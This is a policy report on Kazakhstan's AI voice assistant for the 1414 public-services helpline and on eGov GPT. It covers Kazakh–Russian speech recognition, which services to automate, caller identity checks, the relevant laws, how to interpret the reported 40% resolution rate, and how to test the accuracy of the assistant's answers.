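The best way to improve recognition is to record real calls from people who consent. Staff would need to ask for consent in the caller's language and remove names and identity numbers before anyone transcribes the audio. A small share of callers would be enough to start with. If one in a hundred of 25,000 monthly requests yielded a minute of usable speech, the corporation would have about 50 hours after a year, roughly as much as Talap took from TikTok.

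Some of this audio should be reserved for testing, with separate scores for Kazakh, Russian and mixed calls. The rest can be used to train the model further. Yeshpanov trained Whisper Turbo on only 17 hours of songs and sentences read aloud, and its error rate on the KSC2 test fell from 81.2% to 39.3%. The full series of experiments cost about $25 in computing.

Further training of a model that already works well needs more care, because it can make the model worse at other kinds of speech. When Yeshpanov trained the KSC2-trained model on 12 more hours of read sentences from FLEURS, its error rate on that kind of sentence fell from 11.3% to 7.3%, but its error rate on the broader KSC2 test rose from 9.3% to 13.9%. Similarly, training on calls could make a model worse at calls about other services if most of the recordings concerned a few popular ones. Mixing older recordings back into the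 training should limit this loss of accuracy.

Adding the names of services to the recogniser's vocabulary takes even less work. The list should include the official names in both languages, everyday names such as *spravka*, and the Kazakh and Russian names of cities, with the endings callers are likely to use. Text can help too, because many recognisers use a language model to choose between words that sound alike. Karabaliyev and Kolesnikova built one that treats Kazakh stems and suffixes as separate units. It lowered the error rate on 100 sentences read aloud from 8.1% to 6.9%, a difference of only about 20 words. When they added more than a million sentences from news and web pages, the rate rose above 8% again, though they also had to simplify the model to fit it into memory. For a helpline, a few thousand questions that people have actually asked would probably help more than a huge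 collection of news.

Asking callers to confirm their requests catches some of the remaining errors. In Makhataeva and colleagues' study, people who could see and edit the transcript reduced the Kazakh error rate from 26.3% to 3.4%. Callers can't see a transcript, so they need to hear the request repeated back in a clear synthetic voice. A native speaker who checked 120 of Aristombayeva's Kazakh recordings found 94% mostly intelligible, but 38% differed from the written text in major ways. The voice came from an open model from 2021, and newer ones may be much better, but the corporation should still have Kazakh speakers listen to every service name. Russian loanwords need particular attention because their stress and vowels often don't follow Kazakh rules.

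Callers should also be able to change language at any point. A menu choice of Kazakh or Russian can set the language of the greeting, but it shouldn't restrict the recogniser to that language for the rest of the call. Some models need the language of each utterance to be specified in advance. GigaAM uses one set of letters for all its languages, so it can in principle write a Russian word in the middle of a Kazakh sentence, though its developers report no results for mixed speech. The assistant can reply in the language of the caller's last full sentence. When it transfers a call in Kazakh to an operator, it should choose one who speaks Kazakh, and it shouldn't first ask the caller to try again in Russian.

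## Choosing which services the assistant may handle

An assistant can explain how a service works, look up the caller's own case or complete an application. AI Senim reportedly gives advice, while eGov GPT completes applications. Advice requires no identity check, and a caller can usually recover from a mistake in it, but an official may have to correct a wrong entry in a state register.

### One service at three levels

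Suppose a woman has moved into a flat and needs to register her new address. To advise her, the assistant needs the current rules and a few facts, such as whether she owns or rents the flat and whether children moved with her. It doesn't need her name, because anyone in the same position would get the same answer. A wrong answer will usually lead to a wasted trip or a rejected application. The harm is greater when the assistant wrongly tells someone that they don't qualify for a benefit, because they may never apply, and nobody will notice the mistake.

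A week later she calls again to ask whether the registration has gone through. Answering takes only one more database query, but the assistant now has to find her record and confirm that the caller is the person in it. If the record is out of date, she gets a wrong answer. If someone else is calling, the assistant may reveal her address, and a later correction can't undo that if she moved to escape a violent partner.

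To submit the application itself, the assistant needs the exact address, the names of everyone moving in and her clear consent. If the recogniser mistakes the Russian *pyatnadtsat* (15) for *pyatdesyat* (50), the assistant could register her in a stranger's flat. It should read the whole application back to her before submitting it, even when the recogniser's confidence score is high for every word.

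| Task | What the assistant must know | Identity check | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Current rules and the caller's general circumstances | None | A wasted trip, or a benefit never claimed |
| Look-up | The caller's record | Proof that the caller is the person in the record | Private information reaches someone else |
| Application | Every detail on the form | Proof of identity, plus consent to this application | A false entry in a state register |

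Ukraine's Diia.AI tells people by voice or text which services they are eligible for, shows them records such as their insurance contributions, and requests documents such as income certificates, according to GovInsider's *Ukrainian residents can now speak to its government portal Diia.AI*. Because one product can do all of this, a government can set the limit for each service instead of for the whole assistant.

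The assistant should not decide who receives a benefit or service. Pokidaev (2026) reports in *AI E-Government in Kazakhstan Expands Into Jobs and Benefits* that Kazakhstan planned to introduce algorithms into social assistance from October 2026. The system would collect the information and draft a decision on the payment, but the local government body would make the final decision.

### From AlemGPT to eGov GPT

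The government's text assistants began by giving advice. The state IT company National Information Technologies (NITEC) says its E-Gov AI lets people describe their situation and directs them to the right service. The ministry then started testing an agent that could obtain services for people. At that stage it expected citizens to use such agents on both eGov and ChatGPT, Astana Hub reported, and it planned 50 agents by the end of 2026.

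By April 2026 the main project was AlemGPT. Vice-Minister Dmitry Mun described it at a forum in Shymkent (El.kz, *How 50 AI agents to transform the lives of Kazakhstanis by 2027*, 2026). In his example, a parent asks aloud to move a child to another school, the agent selects the options and fetches the data, and the parent confirms the transfer with a biometric check. Mun said the system ran on a closed network, with a supercomputer in Kazakhstan and a language model that understands Kazakh.

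The ministry dates the launch of eGov GPT to the same month. AlemGPT was most likely renamed eGov GPT, although no source found for this report states this. Both let people obtain services by chatting, and managers from National Information Technologies have presented both. In *This country's AI-driven government overhaul is starting to pay off*, partner content that Euronews published in May, after the launch, Marabai still called the assistant AlemGPT and described it as already launched.

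Officials have since given several figures for its size.

| Date in 2026 | Services available | Target for the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August | 50, about 30% of requests | 150 services, about 70% of requests |
| 26 August | 50 | "At least another 150" |
| 6 October | 51 | 150 services, 80% of traffic |
| 30 November | About 50 | 150 services |

The target is almost certainly 150 services in total. On 11 August Prime Minister Bektenov told the ministry to raise the number to 150, according to Abuova (2026) in *eGov GPT Expansion Advances Kazakhstan's Digital Government Push*. The report on gov.kz two weeks later said that 150 would be added, which would bring the total to about 200. But in October Madiyev, the minister responsible, said that the assistant would cover the 150 most requested services by the end of the year, according to Astana TV's *Жыл соңына дейін eGov GPT арқылы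 150-ге жуық қызмет қолжетімді болады* (2026).

Ahn gave the latest count as "about 50" at the end of November, which leaves roughly 100 services to add in a month. The count rose by only one between August and October. Developers may be holding back a large batch to release at once, but otherwise the government will miss the target by a wide margin.

The percentages are harder to believe than the counts. If the first 50 services account for 30% of requests, they average 0.6% each. To bring the total to 80%, the next 100 would have to average 0.5% each, making them almost as popular as the services officials describe as the most requested. According to gov.kz, First Vice Minister Konyashkin has also said that the top ten services alone make up 79–80% of traffic. Ten services can't make up 80% of a total if the 50 most popular make up only 30% of it. Perhaps "requests" and "traffic" count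 different things, or the 50 leave out some of the ten. Konyashkin may also have meant the 150.

People used eGov GPT more than 150,000 times in its first four months. That is about 37,500 times a month, somewhat more than the 25,000 to 30,000 monthly requests AI Senim reportedly takes. eGov GPT had delivered more than 20,000 services by an earlier, unspecified date. If both totals covered the same period, about one use in seven would have ended with a service. The true share could be higher because the count of services is older. Some people presumably only wanted to ask a question or try the assistant out.

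AI Senim can reportedly advise on more than 100 services, about twice as many as eGov GPT can provide. Adding a service to AI Senim requires an accurate description of the procedure in two languages. Adding one to eGov GPT also requires a working connection to the agency's system, a form the software can fill in and a way for the applicant to confirm it. The corporation's 2025 voice bot could likewise advise on far more services than it could provide.

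### One assistant or several

Officials want a single assistant so that citizens don't need to know how the state is organised. Madiyev told the government in August that people used to work out for themselves which agency to approach, which form to fill in and which certificates to collect. Время reported that they can now write "my child is starting school this year" and eGov GPT finds the service. A manager at National Information Technologies told Marabai that citizens otherwise have to deal with more than 400 services spread across 20 systems.

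The argument for a single assistant is strongest when a life event involves several agencies. Parents can already register a birth online, apply for benefits and join a kindergarten waiting list in about 15 minutes, according to Marabai. If each agency had its own assistant, they would have to start again at every step.

There are also reasons to avoid duplication. Two assistants with separate catalogues can give different answers about the same fee, and every rule change means correcting both. Since the start of 2026, the government has also had a moratorium on new state information systems outside QazTech, its shared development platform.

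People use eGov GPT through the eGov Mobile app, as Astana TV notes, and through terminals in the new digital offices. The app is little use to someone who has no smartphone, struggles to read a screen or has never set up an account. More than 70% of the population uses the eGov portal or app, according to Marabai. The remaining population, up to 30%, includes young children. According to a note on the prime minister's website (2026), 95.9% of public services are available by smartphone, and more than 3,000 further villages are due to get high-speed cable connections by the end of 2027. Many of these villages may already have mobile internet, but a phone call works even where the internet connection is poor.

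A telephone assistant also helps many blind people and those who find typing difficult. It doesn't help deaf people, and it will often fail people whose speech is hard to understand, so the state can't rely on the telephone alone either. Ukraine uses both channels, with Diia.AI alongside the separate assistant on the State Employment Service's hotline.

The best answer to both arguments is to keep the telephone line and connect it to the same catalogue as the app. AI Senim would then use the same records as eGov GPT, and officials would need to update a changed fee only once. The order Ahn describes, to connect agencies' own agents to eGov GPT, takes a similar approach.

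A shared catalogue would also make it easier for callers to apply for a service after getting advice. After the woman with the new flat hears the rules, AI Senim could text her a link that opens the right service in eGov GPT. If she has no smartphone, it should offer to connect her to an operator or direct her to the nearest service centre, since sending her back to the app would defeat the purpose of the telephone line.

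### Checking who is calling

eGov GPT has an advantage here, because people who use it in the app can log in before they ask for anything personal. A telephone assistant begins with a voice and a phone number, and neither is good evidence of identity. Callers can falsify the number that appears, and families share phones.

A helpline might next ask for the individual identification number, which every citizen has. The Republic of Kazakhstan's Digital Code (2026) makes it the unique identifier for individuals. The assistant can use the number to find the right record, but employers, banks and relatives may know it too, so knowing it doesn't prove who is speaking.

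A face check is stronger, and Kazakhstan has a national biometric authentication system, which the Digital Code defines as a system for faces. But an ordinary call carries no picture, so the assistant would have to send the caller to the app, which excludes the people who most need the telephone.

That leaves one-time codes sent by text message, which work on any mobile phone and show that the caller has the phone registered to the person in the record. However, the Digital Code classes these codes as "digital verification", an expression of consent that follows authentication. A code can therefore confirm that a person agrees to something once the system has identified them, but it doesn't appear to be legally sufficient for the identification itself.

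Recognising callers by their voices is now the weakest way to confirm who they are. Software can copy a voice from a short recording, and many people have left such recordings in voice messages or on social media. Traditional telephone lines also remove the high frequencies that might help to expose a copy. The assistant should never unlock a record or authorise an application because a caller's voice matches a stored sample, but it could ask for more proof if the voice doesn't match.

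Fraudsters can also get past codes without cloning a voice. One fraudster calls the helpline and gives the victim's identification number, and the assistant sends a code to the victim's phone. An accomplice posing as an official is already on the phone with the victim and asks for the code "to cancel a suspicious application". The message should therefore name the action the code authorises, such as registering a new address, and warn the recipient not to share the code with anyone who has called them.

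An official voice assistant also gives fraudsters a new voice to imitate. Once people are used to a synthetic voice asking for their identification number, they may trust a fraudulent call that uses the same voice. Messages from 1414 are already familiar. In a trial in the Pavlodar region in July, the state sent 39,000 messages to potential jobseekers, Pokidaev reports, and the new employment service will send some of its offers from that number. The corporation could adopt a rule, and repeat it often, that its assistant never asks for a code in a call it makes. Anyone in doubt can hang up and dial 1414.

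An identification number and a code sent to the registered phone may be enough for look-ups with harmless answers, such as whether an application is ready. The assistant can send more sensitive information, such as an address, to the person's eGov account, where an impostor on the telephone won't see it.

Applications that need an electronic signature are awkward to handle on a call. The Digital Code requires the signing software to let people review the document first, sign only after they explicitly confirm, and give them the chance to save a copy. Some applications may not need a signature, because the Code accepts digital authentication as an expression of the applicant's will to receive a state service, but the assistant would still have to identify the caller. It would be safer for the assistant to prepare a draft that the caller checks and confirms in the app or at a service centre.

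If someone fails an identity check, the assistant should tell them where they can identify themselves in another way. Under the Digital Code, people who can't identify themselves digitally are entitled to receive public services after identifying themselves by another method that the law allows.

### What the law requires

The main rules on AI are in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which the president signed on 17 November 2025. The law took effect on 18 January 2026, according to EY (2025). The Digital Code followed on 9 January 2026 and came into force on 10 July according to Astana Hub (2026), or 12 July according to Moore Kazakhstan (2026). Both laws were therefore in force when Government for Citizens reportedly presented AI Senim in October.

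Article 21 of the AI law requires that users be told when a service uses an AI system. It does not specify the wording or timing, but on a telephone line the greeting is the obvious place. Article 16 gives people the right to refuse to deal with an AI system unless a law obliges them to, so the greeting should also tell callers how to reach a person.

The law separately requires what it calls synthetic results, including audio that simulates an individual's voice, to carry a machine-readable mark and a warning that people can perceive. This definition would probably cover a synthetic voice copied from a well-known newsreader, but it may not cover one that resembles nobody in particular. The corporation can avoid the question by choosing a voice that imitates no real person.

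Several other provisions affect the design of a helpline:

- Article 17 bans systems that determine people's emotions without their consent, except where other laws allow it. An assistant that listens for anger in a caller's voice and then transfers the call could break this rule. Counting failed attempts is legally safer as well as earlier.
- Article 15 entitles users to see a user agreement before they start. Few callers would listen to one, so a short spoken summary and a text message with a link may be the most practical solution.
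- Article 6 rules out discrimination by language or place of residence. It is an open question whether an assistant that understands Russian much better than Kazakh would violate it.

The law also requires owners to classify their systems by risk, based on what would happen if the system stopped working. An advisory assistant looks like a minimal risk by that test, because callers could still reach an operator. The test doesn't consider the harm from an assistant that keeps working but gives people wrong answers. Article 18 does more to address this problem by requiring owners to analyse known and foreseeable risks and update the analysis at least once a year.

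A caller who loses money because of wrong advice can claim damages under the Civil Code, but Khamidullina and Greshnikov (2026), in *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan*, doubt that this helps much. The two lawyers note that the Code has no special rules for AI and that a claimant normally has to prove fault and a direct causal link. They consider fault virtually impossible to prove when the harm comes from complex machine learning. By contrast, courts frequently hold companies liable for breaching personal data rules. An operator therefore faces more legal risk from disclosing an address than from misstating a fee.

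Personal data law matters as soon as the assistant opens a record. Khamidullina and Greshnikov say that organisations using chatbots must tell people how automated processing of their data works, what its consequences are and how to object. Automated processing that changes a person's legal rights requires explicit consent. This applies more clearly to an application than to a look-up, and it hardly applies to general advice if the assistant doesn't ask who is calling. Even then, a recording of the call can contain personal data, because callers often volunteer their names and circumstances.

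People can ask an organisation to delete their data, but the Digital Code makes exceptions, including for data needed to provide public services. The corporation could probably keep the record of an application under that exception, but it would have a weaker case for keeping the audio of a general question. The details may have changed, because the Senate approved amendments on digitalisation and personal data protection in June 2026.

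When a decision is fully automated, Article 43 of the Digital Code also gives people the right to ask for an explanation of the main factors and, if the decision affects their rights, for a review by a qualified person. The procedures depend on other legislation. These rights should rarely apply when the assistant only prepares an application, because someone else makes the decision, but they might apply if it rejects an application on its own.

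### Keeping data in Kazakhstan

Konyashkin said in August that government employees can't use AI models that process data on servers outside Kazakhstan, according to gov.kz. He was speaking about officials' own work with documents and letters. It isn't clear whether the ban also covers employees of a state corporation or a system the public calls.

The AI law assigns data with legally restricted access to "local" systems, which train and run on the owner's infrastructure with no connection to public telecommunications networks. Open systems, whose architecture and parameters are free to use and modify, may also process this data if they comply with the legislation on informatisation. The Digital Code refers to restricted personal data, so the records behind a look-up may well fall under these rules. A telephone assistant can't itself be a local system, because it needs a public network to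 answer calls.

If the corporation wanted to keep the records on a local system, it could divide the assistant in two. The part that talks to callers would hold only the general rules. To look up a record, it would send an identification number and a narrow question to a closed system, which would return a short answer such as "ready" or "documents missing". The language model that talks to callers would never receive the whole record, so a caller couldn't trick it into reading the record aloud. The ministry would have to settle whether regulators would accept such a link as compatible with a local system.

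Foreign hosting is less clearly forbidden for general advice, but it would still send callers' voices abroad. Khamidullina and Greshnikov note that the law restricts transfers of personal data to foreign platforms without the user's proper consent. Asking for that consent would lengthen every call, and the corporation would need another way to serve callers who refuse. Models that run in Kazakhstan avoid the problem, though they may answer a little more slowly.

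### Sorting the services

A helpline with 100 services should decide for each service how far the assistant may go. Giving advice is a good start for services that people ask about often and that have stable rules with few exceptions. If nobody is updating the catalogue as agencies rebuild services for eGov 3.0, the assistant should pass questions about those services to an operator.

Questions about whether someone qualifies for a benefit need care, even when they sound simple. The assistant can read out the conditions and explain how to apply, but it shouldn't tell a caller that applying is pointless. A family wrongly told that they don't qualify could lose months of payments, while an unnecessary application takes only some of an official's time.

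Application status is the natural first choice for look-ups, because many people want to know it and the answer can be short. The assistant should not give out addresses, family relationships, medical records or criminal records by telephone, even to callers who pass the identity check.

The safest documents for the assistant to request are extracts from records the state already holds, provided they go only to the eGov account of the person named in them. An impostor who persuaded the assistant to order a certificate would gain nothing, because it would go to the victim's account. A request to register an address, however, changes a record and can affect the owner of the flat as well as the tenant. AI Senim could explain that service to anyone who calls, but the tenant should confirm the application in the app or in front of a consultant.

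## What the published figures show

If the reported figures are right, AI Senim receives 25,000 to 30,000 requests a month and resolves 40% of them, or 10,000 to 12,000, while the other 15,000 to 18,000 end in some other way. Both numbers are small compared with the traffic on 1414. A 40% resolution rate could mean anything from a useful service to one that many callers give up on.

### Compared with all calls to 1414

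The 1414 line took more than 30 million calls in 2023, or about 2.5 million a month, according to Government for Citizens' *More than 30 million calls received by 1414 in 2023*. Kenzhegaliyev, the head of the corporation, gave a 2024 total of 27.1 million, or 2.26 million a month, at the government session covered in the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Modern solutions to improve public service delivery quality introduced in Kazakhstan*. No total for 2025 or 2026 was found.

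AI Senim's load equals 1.1% to 1.3% of the helpline's 2024 calls, and the requests it resolves equal about 0.5%. The two sets of figures cover different years, and AI Senim may not work on 1414. It is still fairly safe to conclude that its share is small, because the helpline's call volume would have to fall by almost 90% before AI Senim's share reached 10%.

The only figure for 2026 covers enquiries about the tax reform. People sent about 135,500 of them in January through 1414, messaging apps and chatbots, according to a report on the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's website. Operators were handling 13,000 to 14,000 a day, so they handled as many in two days as AI Senim does in a month. A new tax code brings an unusual rush, so these numbers are a poor guide to the rest of the year.

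The yearly totals also need some caution. The 1414 call center opened in November 2011, according to eGov.kz's *Integrated Call Center 1414*, and Government for Citizens reported more than 40 million requests in the center's first ten years, an average of more than 4 million a year. Yet the corporation's growth figures imply 23 or 24 million calls in 2022 alone. Demand may have jumped during the pandemic, but the corporation may also have changed what it counts.

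The number of operators is another sign that the 30 million calls probably include many that ended in a recorded menu or a queue. In 2023 the helpline had more than 500 operators, and callers used its voice bot more than 5 million times. If operators answered the other 25 million calls, each took about 50,000 that year, or 200 every working day. Over eight hours with no breaks, that allows at most 2 minutes 24 seconds per call. The average at a tax helpline in Azerbaijan is 3 minutes 40 seconds. If many calls did end in a menu or a queue, AI Senim's share of actual conversations is higher than 1%, though still low.

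### Two different 40 percents

Kenzhegaliyev also said that the voice bot processed 20% of 1414's traffic in 2024 and that the corporation planned to raise this to 40% in 2025. That target is the share of all calls that go to the bot, whereas the 40% now reported for AI Senim is the share of its own requests that it resolves without a person. A bot could take 40% of a helpline's calls and still pass nearly all of them to operators.

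The call volumes also differ widely. Twenty percent of 27.1 million is 5.4 million calls a year, or about 450,000 a month, roughly sixteen times AI Senim's reported load. AI Senim is therefore unlikely to be the old bot doing the same job under a new name. A pilot on a small share of calls, or a separate channel, would fit the numbers better.

Speculatively, the 25,000 to 30,000 calls a month reported for AI Senim may be a daily figure that was misreported. In 2024 the 1414 line received about 74,000 calls a day, and 40% of that is 29,600, just inside the reported range. If the figure is daily, and "resolved without a person" originally meant "taken by the bot", then the voice bot had reached its target for 2025. It would be handling about thirty times as many calls as reported, and nobody outside the corporation would know how many callers got what they needed. The match could easily be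 a coincidence. The original announcement would settle the question, or failing that, a single monthly total from the corporation.

### What "resolved" can mean

The easiest thing for a helpline to count is the containment rate, the share of calls that end without a handover to an operator, because the phone system records every transfer. But even if the monthly figures are correct, the containment rate does not distinguish callers who got the right answer from those who hung up in anger.

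The resolution rate is the share of calls in which the caller's need was met. It is the number the public would care about, but no phone system records it directly, so helplines have to estimate it by asking callers or checking who calls again.

The assistant can easily ask callers "Did that answer your question?" at the end of the call or in a text message afterwards, but most people don't reply, and those who do may not be typical. Suppose AI Senim gets 27,500 calls in a month and 11,000 of them end without a handover. If 2,200 of those callers answer the question and 1,980 say yes, the corporation could report that the assistant helped 90% of them. If only 60% of the 8,800 who didn't answer got what they needed, the true share for the 11,000 calls is 66%, and the resolution rate for all calls is 26%.

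Callers can also be wrong about whether the assistant helped them, as the simulated callers in the electricity-company test often were. For example, a caller who gets a confident answer about the wrong certificate may report that the assistant helped, and only discover the mistake at the service centre.

Repeat calls catch some of these cases. If 15% of the 11,000 callers ring again about the same matter, that removes 1,650 and leaves 9,350:

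9,350 / 27,500 = 34%.

The rate falls from 40% to 34% even though the assistant hasn't changed. The adjusted rate is the containment rate multiplied by the share of contained callers who don't ring back. It would be 38% if 5% rang back and 28% if 30% did.

Counting repeat calls also prevents failed calls from being recorded as resolved. If a man asks about his disability payment, gets a useless answer, calls twice more and then gives up, all three calls count as resolved under the containment measure because none was handed over.

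The measure can count successful calls as failures and miss real failures. Someone who learns how to apply on Monday and rings on Friday to ask whether the application is ready counts as a repeat caller, even though the first call answered their question. Someone who goes to a service centre after a bad answer isn't counted. A week is long enough to catch a person who didn't understand the answer, but not an applicant whose papers come back after two weeks because one was missing. Since families share phones, the helpline should match repeat calls by service as well as by phone number.

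The word "request" is just as vague, since it could mean a call or a single question within a call. If a caller asks three questions, gets two answers and needs an operator for the third, the assistant has resolved two of three requests if each question counts, but none if the whole call counts as one request. Counting questions would usually give a higher resolution rate, and would also mean that fewer than 25,000 people use AI Senim each month.

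### Hang-ups and night calls

Some people hang up as soon as they hear a machine. Because no handover takes place, a careless count puts them among the successes. Suppose that 3,000 of the 11,000 contained calls ended this way, before the caller had asked for anything. The same month then yields several rates, all of which somebody could defend:

| What counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
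| Every call without a handover | 11,000 / 27,500 | 40% |
| Early hang-ups count as failures | 8,000 / 27,500 | 29% |
| Early hang-ups left out completely | 8,000 / 24,500 | 33% |
| Early hang-ups left out, and 15% of the rest ring again | 6,800 / 24,500 | 28% |

Early hang-ups can reasonably be left out when judging the quality of the answers, because those calls ended before the assistant could answer. They should be counted when judging the service as a whole, because these callers didn't get what they wanted. Later hang-ups are harder to classify, since a caller who leaves halfway through a list of documents may be fed up or may already have heard the item they needed.

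A helpline can track what happened to the callers it lost. *Çağrı Mərkəzi 2026-cı ilin yanvar-iyun ayları üzrə görülmüş işlər haqqında HESABAT* (2026), a half-yearly report by Azerbaijan's State Tax Service on the tax call centre mentioned above, counts 291,535 incoming live calls. Staff answered 238,355 (81.8%) and lost 53,180 (18.2%). The report divides the lost calls into groups, such as people who rang again and got through, people whom the centre rang back, and people who had waited less than ten seconds. The average wait was 1 minute 29 seconds. These calls were to human staff, so the percentages don't show how AI Senim performs, but the same breakdown would work for an assistant.

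Night calls can distort the containment rate even more than hang-ups. The voice bot on 1414 works around the clock. If AI Senim does too, and no operators are on duty for part of the night, it can't hand over any calls in those hours, so all of them count as contained, whatever the assistant says. Suppose a fifth of the 27,500 calls, or 5,500, came in those hours. They would make up half of the 11,000 contained calls, and the assistant would have contained only 5,500 of the other 22,000, or 25%. Shortening the operators' hours could therefore raise the containment rate without any improvement in the assistant.

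### Which calls the assistant gets

Even a carefully measured rate depends on what people ask. The overall rate is an average of the rates for each kind of call, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose the assistant resolves 60% of simple questions, such as what to bring for a new passport, and 20% of complicated ones, such as a dispute over a benefit. With equal numbers of each,

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%.

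The same assistant would reach 50% if three quarters of the calls were simple, but only 30% if a quarter were. Such a drop could well happen in Kazakhstan. As people take their simple questions to eGov GPT and the new portal, the remaining calls will be harder on average, and AI Senim's rate may fall even as the assistant improves. The rate may also rise only because a popular, easy service was added to the list.

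In 2023, people most often asked 1414 about passports, identity cards, driving licences and benefits for the birth and care of a child. These are presumably among the 100 or so services AI Senim covers. The service centres offered 1,296 types of service when Kenzhegaliyev reported to the government. AI Senim's list is about 8% of that number, but it could easily cover most of the questions people ask.

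Operators on 1414 also answer questions about employment, health insurance, medical care, legal problems and eOtinish, the state's system for complaints and appeals. AI Senim apparently gets only about one call in a hundred, and those calls may reach it through a menu option, a separate number, random selection or the caller's own choice. If the calls are selected at random, the 40% resolution rate would be a fair forecast for the whole helpline. If a menu sends AI Senim only questions about the services it covers, the rate for the whole helpline would be lower. For example, if those services made up 60% of all calls and AI Senim answered every caller, it would resolve about 24% of calls (0.6 × 40%), because it would have to pass on questions about anything else. Callers who choose a machine over a person are probably also more comfortable with one, so their results would be better than average.

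This matters most when officials decide whether to expand the assistant. A pilot on easy calls from willing callers can produce an accurate figure of 40%, but results a year later can fall far short of it.

### Why eGov GPT is no yardstick

The nearest domestic comparison is eGov GPT, which was used 150,000 times in four months. Those uses may include completed applications, abandoned ones and requests unrelated to public services, so the figure does not measure how many requests were resolved.

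Two accounts of the August government session, both from the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, differ on what the figure of 150,000 counts. *All State Bodies of Kazakhstan Transferred to Unified QazTech Development Platform* reports that citizens used the assistant more than 150,000 times, while *Year of Digitalization and AI, Implementation of the Digital Qazaqstan Strategy* reports that more than 150,000 citizens used it. If each person used it three times, the first would mean about 50,000 people and the second about 450,000 uses. The first is more likely, because Pokidaev also quotes the minister as referring to uses.

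Success rates are also hard to compare, because delivering a service is a much harder task than explaining one. AI Senim's 40% therefore doesn't make it three times as good as eGov GPT, where perhaps one use in seven ended with a delivered service.

Ahn similarly objects that usage counts in general can't show whether a request typed in Kazakh at a terminal in Shymkent leads to the right service on the first try. Ahn wants testers to follow each request to eGov GPT through to its outcome, in both languages, and the government to publish the results. The same demand applies to a telephone assistant, whose callers have no screen to help them notice a mistake.

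### What the corporation would need to publish

Government for Citizens could make the 40% meaningful with a few numbers for one named month. Most of them should already be in its phone records:

- How many calls the assistant took, how many 1414 took in total, and how the system chose which calls went to the assistant.
- How many of the assistant's calls ended in a handover, how many callers hung up before asking anything, and how many calls came when no operator was available.
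- How many callers who never reached an operator rang again about the same service within seven days.
- In how many of a random sample of calls without a handover the caller got a correct and complete answer. Staff would have to listen to these calls, but 400 are enough to estimate the share to within about five percentage points. If 40% of all calls end without a handover, the error in the overall resolution rate is then only about two points.
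- The same figures for Kazakh, Russian and mixed calls, since an assistant that resolved 55% of calls in Russian and 25% in Kazakh would also average 40% if it received equal numbers of each.

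## Testing the answers

No published test shows how often AI Senim gives callers the right answer. The closest evidence from Kazakhstan is for eGov AI, an earlier text assistant, which answered 84% of Kazakh-language questions correctly when staff checked its replies. Governments abroad often publish how many calls their assistants take, but rarely how often the answers are correct. A small team could measure AI Senim's accuracy in a few weeks.

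### Choosing the questions

Test questions should come from real calls. Staff who invent questions tend to use official wording, such as "Which documents are required for state registration of a birth?" This wording resembles the text in the assistant's catalogue, so the software finds the right record easily. A parent is more likely to say "We had the baby in Almaty but we live in Taraz, so where do we go?"

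Government for Citizens could draw questions at random from a month of recorded calls to 1414, remove names and identification numbers, and keep the callers' own words. It should include calls that operators took, because people with difficult questions may avoid the assistant. It should also include some questions that have no good automated answer, such as disputes over benefits, to check whether the assistant passes them on.

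A random draw gives popular services the most questions, so the result estimates the error rate that callers experience, but rare services may not appear. In a draw of 456 questions, a service that accounts for 0.2% of calls has a 40% chance of being missed. Testers can add a few questions about each rare service, as long as they report those results separately.

Service experts should write the correct answers before anyone phones the assistant. If they hear its reply first, they may accept a fluent but incomplete answer. For each question, they need to list the facts a caller must hear, the source and date of the rule, and whether an operator should take the call. Two experts should do this independently. Where they disagree, the rule is probably unclear, and operators may be giving different answers too.

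Developers shouldn't see the test questions. According to Astana Hub, Vice-Minister Dmitry Mun said that staff at public service centres submit hundreds of questions a day to the government's first AI agent so developers can find its weak areas and train it further. This is a good way to improve an assistant, but those questions are then no longer a fair test of it. If an assistant fails 250 of 1,000 questions and developers fix those 250 answers, it will score 100% on the old set but perhaps only slightly better than before on a new one.

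### Making the calls

Testers should phone the assistant even if typing would be quicker. A typed test leaves out speech recognition, where word error rates are much higher in Kazakh than in Russian. It also leaves out interruptions, background noise and the trouble callers have remembering a list of documents.

Each tester gets a card that describes a situation, such as "Your son has lost his birth certificate. Find out how to get another one and what it costs." Testers put the request in their own words, because people who read a sentence aloud speak more clearly than callers do. The testers should include pensioners and people from different regions, and some should call from a kitchen with the television on. After the call, each tester writes down what they would do next. Sometimes the recording contains the right answer but the tester's note is wrong, which means the assistant spoke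 too fast or put the important part in the middle of a long list.

Native speakers should make separate sets of calls in Kazakh and in Russian, and a third set should mix the two languages. The Kazakh and Russian callers should use the same cards so that their results can be compared.

### Grading errors by harm

A plain error rate treats a wrong lunch hour and a wrongly refused benefit as equal. Graders can avoid this by sorting the answers into a few levels:

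| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct | The caller hears the right documents, fee and place to apply |
| Minor error | The assistant gives the wrong lunch hour for an office |
| Costly error | It leaves out a document, so the caller has to make a second trip |
| Serious error | It tells an eligible family not to apply for a benefit, or gives a late date for an appeal |

Suppose two versions of an assistant each make 23 errors in 456 calls, an error rate of 5%. The first makes 20 minor errors and three costly ones, while the second makes eight minor, ten costly and five serious ones. The first is clearly better, although both have the same error rate.

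Unnecessary handovers need their own count. An assistant that transfers every call gives no wrong answers, and it is also useless.

### How many calls to make

The number of test calls depends on how precise the result has to be. The usual formula is

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where n is the number of calls, p is the expected error rate, d is the acceptable margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To estimate an error rate near 5% to within two percentage points,

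n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 456.

The corporation would need 456 calls in each language. If it split 456 calls equally between Kazakh and Russian, the margin of error for each language would grow to 2.8 percentage points.

A less accurate assistant needs a larger test. The last row below uses the 16% error rate that eGov AI had in Kazakh.

| Expected error rate | Calls needed for a margin of 2 points | Margin with 456 calls |
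|---|---|---|
| 5% | 456 | 2.0 points |
| 10% | 864 | 2.8 points |
| 16% | 1,291 | 3.4 points |

The formula assumes that the question for each call is drawn independently. If testers picked 46 services at random and made ten calls about each, they would learn less than from 460 separately drawn questions, because one wrong record can lead to wrong answers in all ten calls about a service. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between calls about the same service, the 460 calls would give only as much information as about 124 independent ones, and the margin would almost double to 3.8 points.

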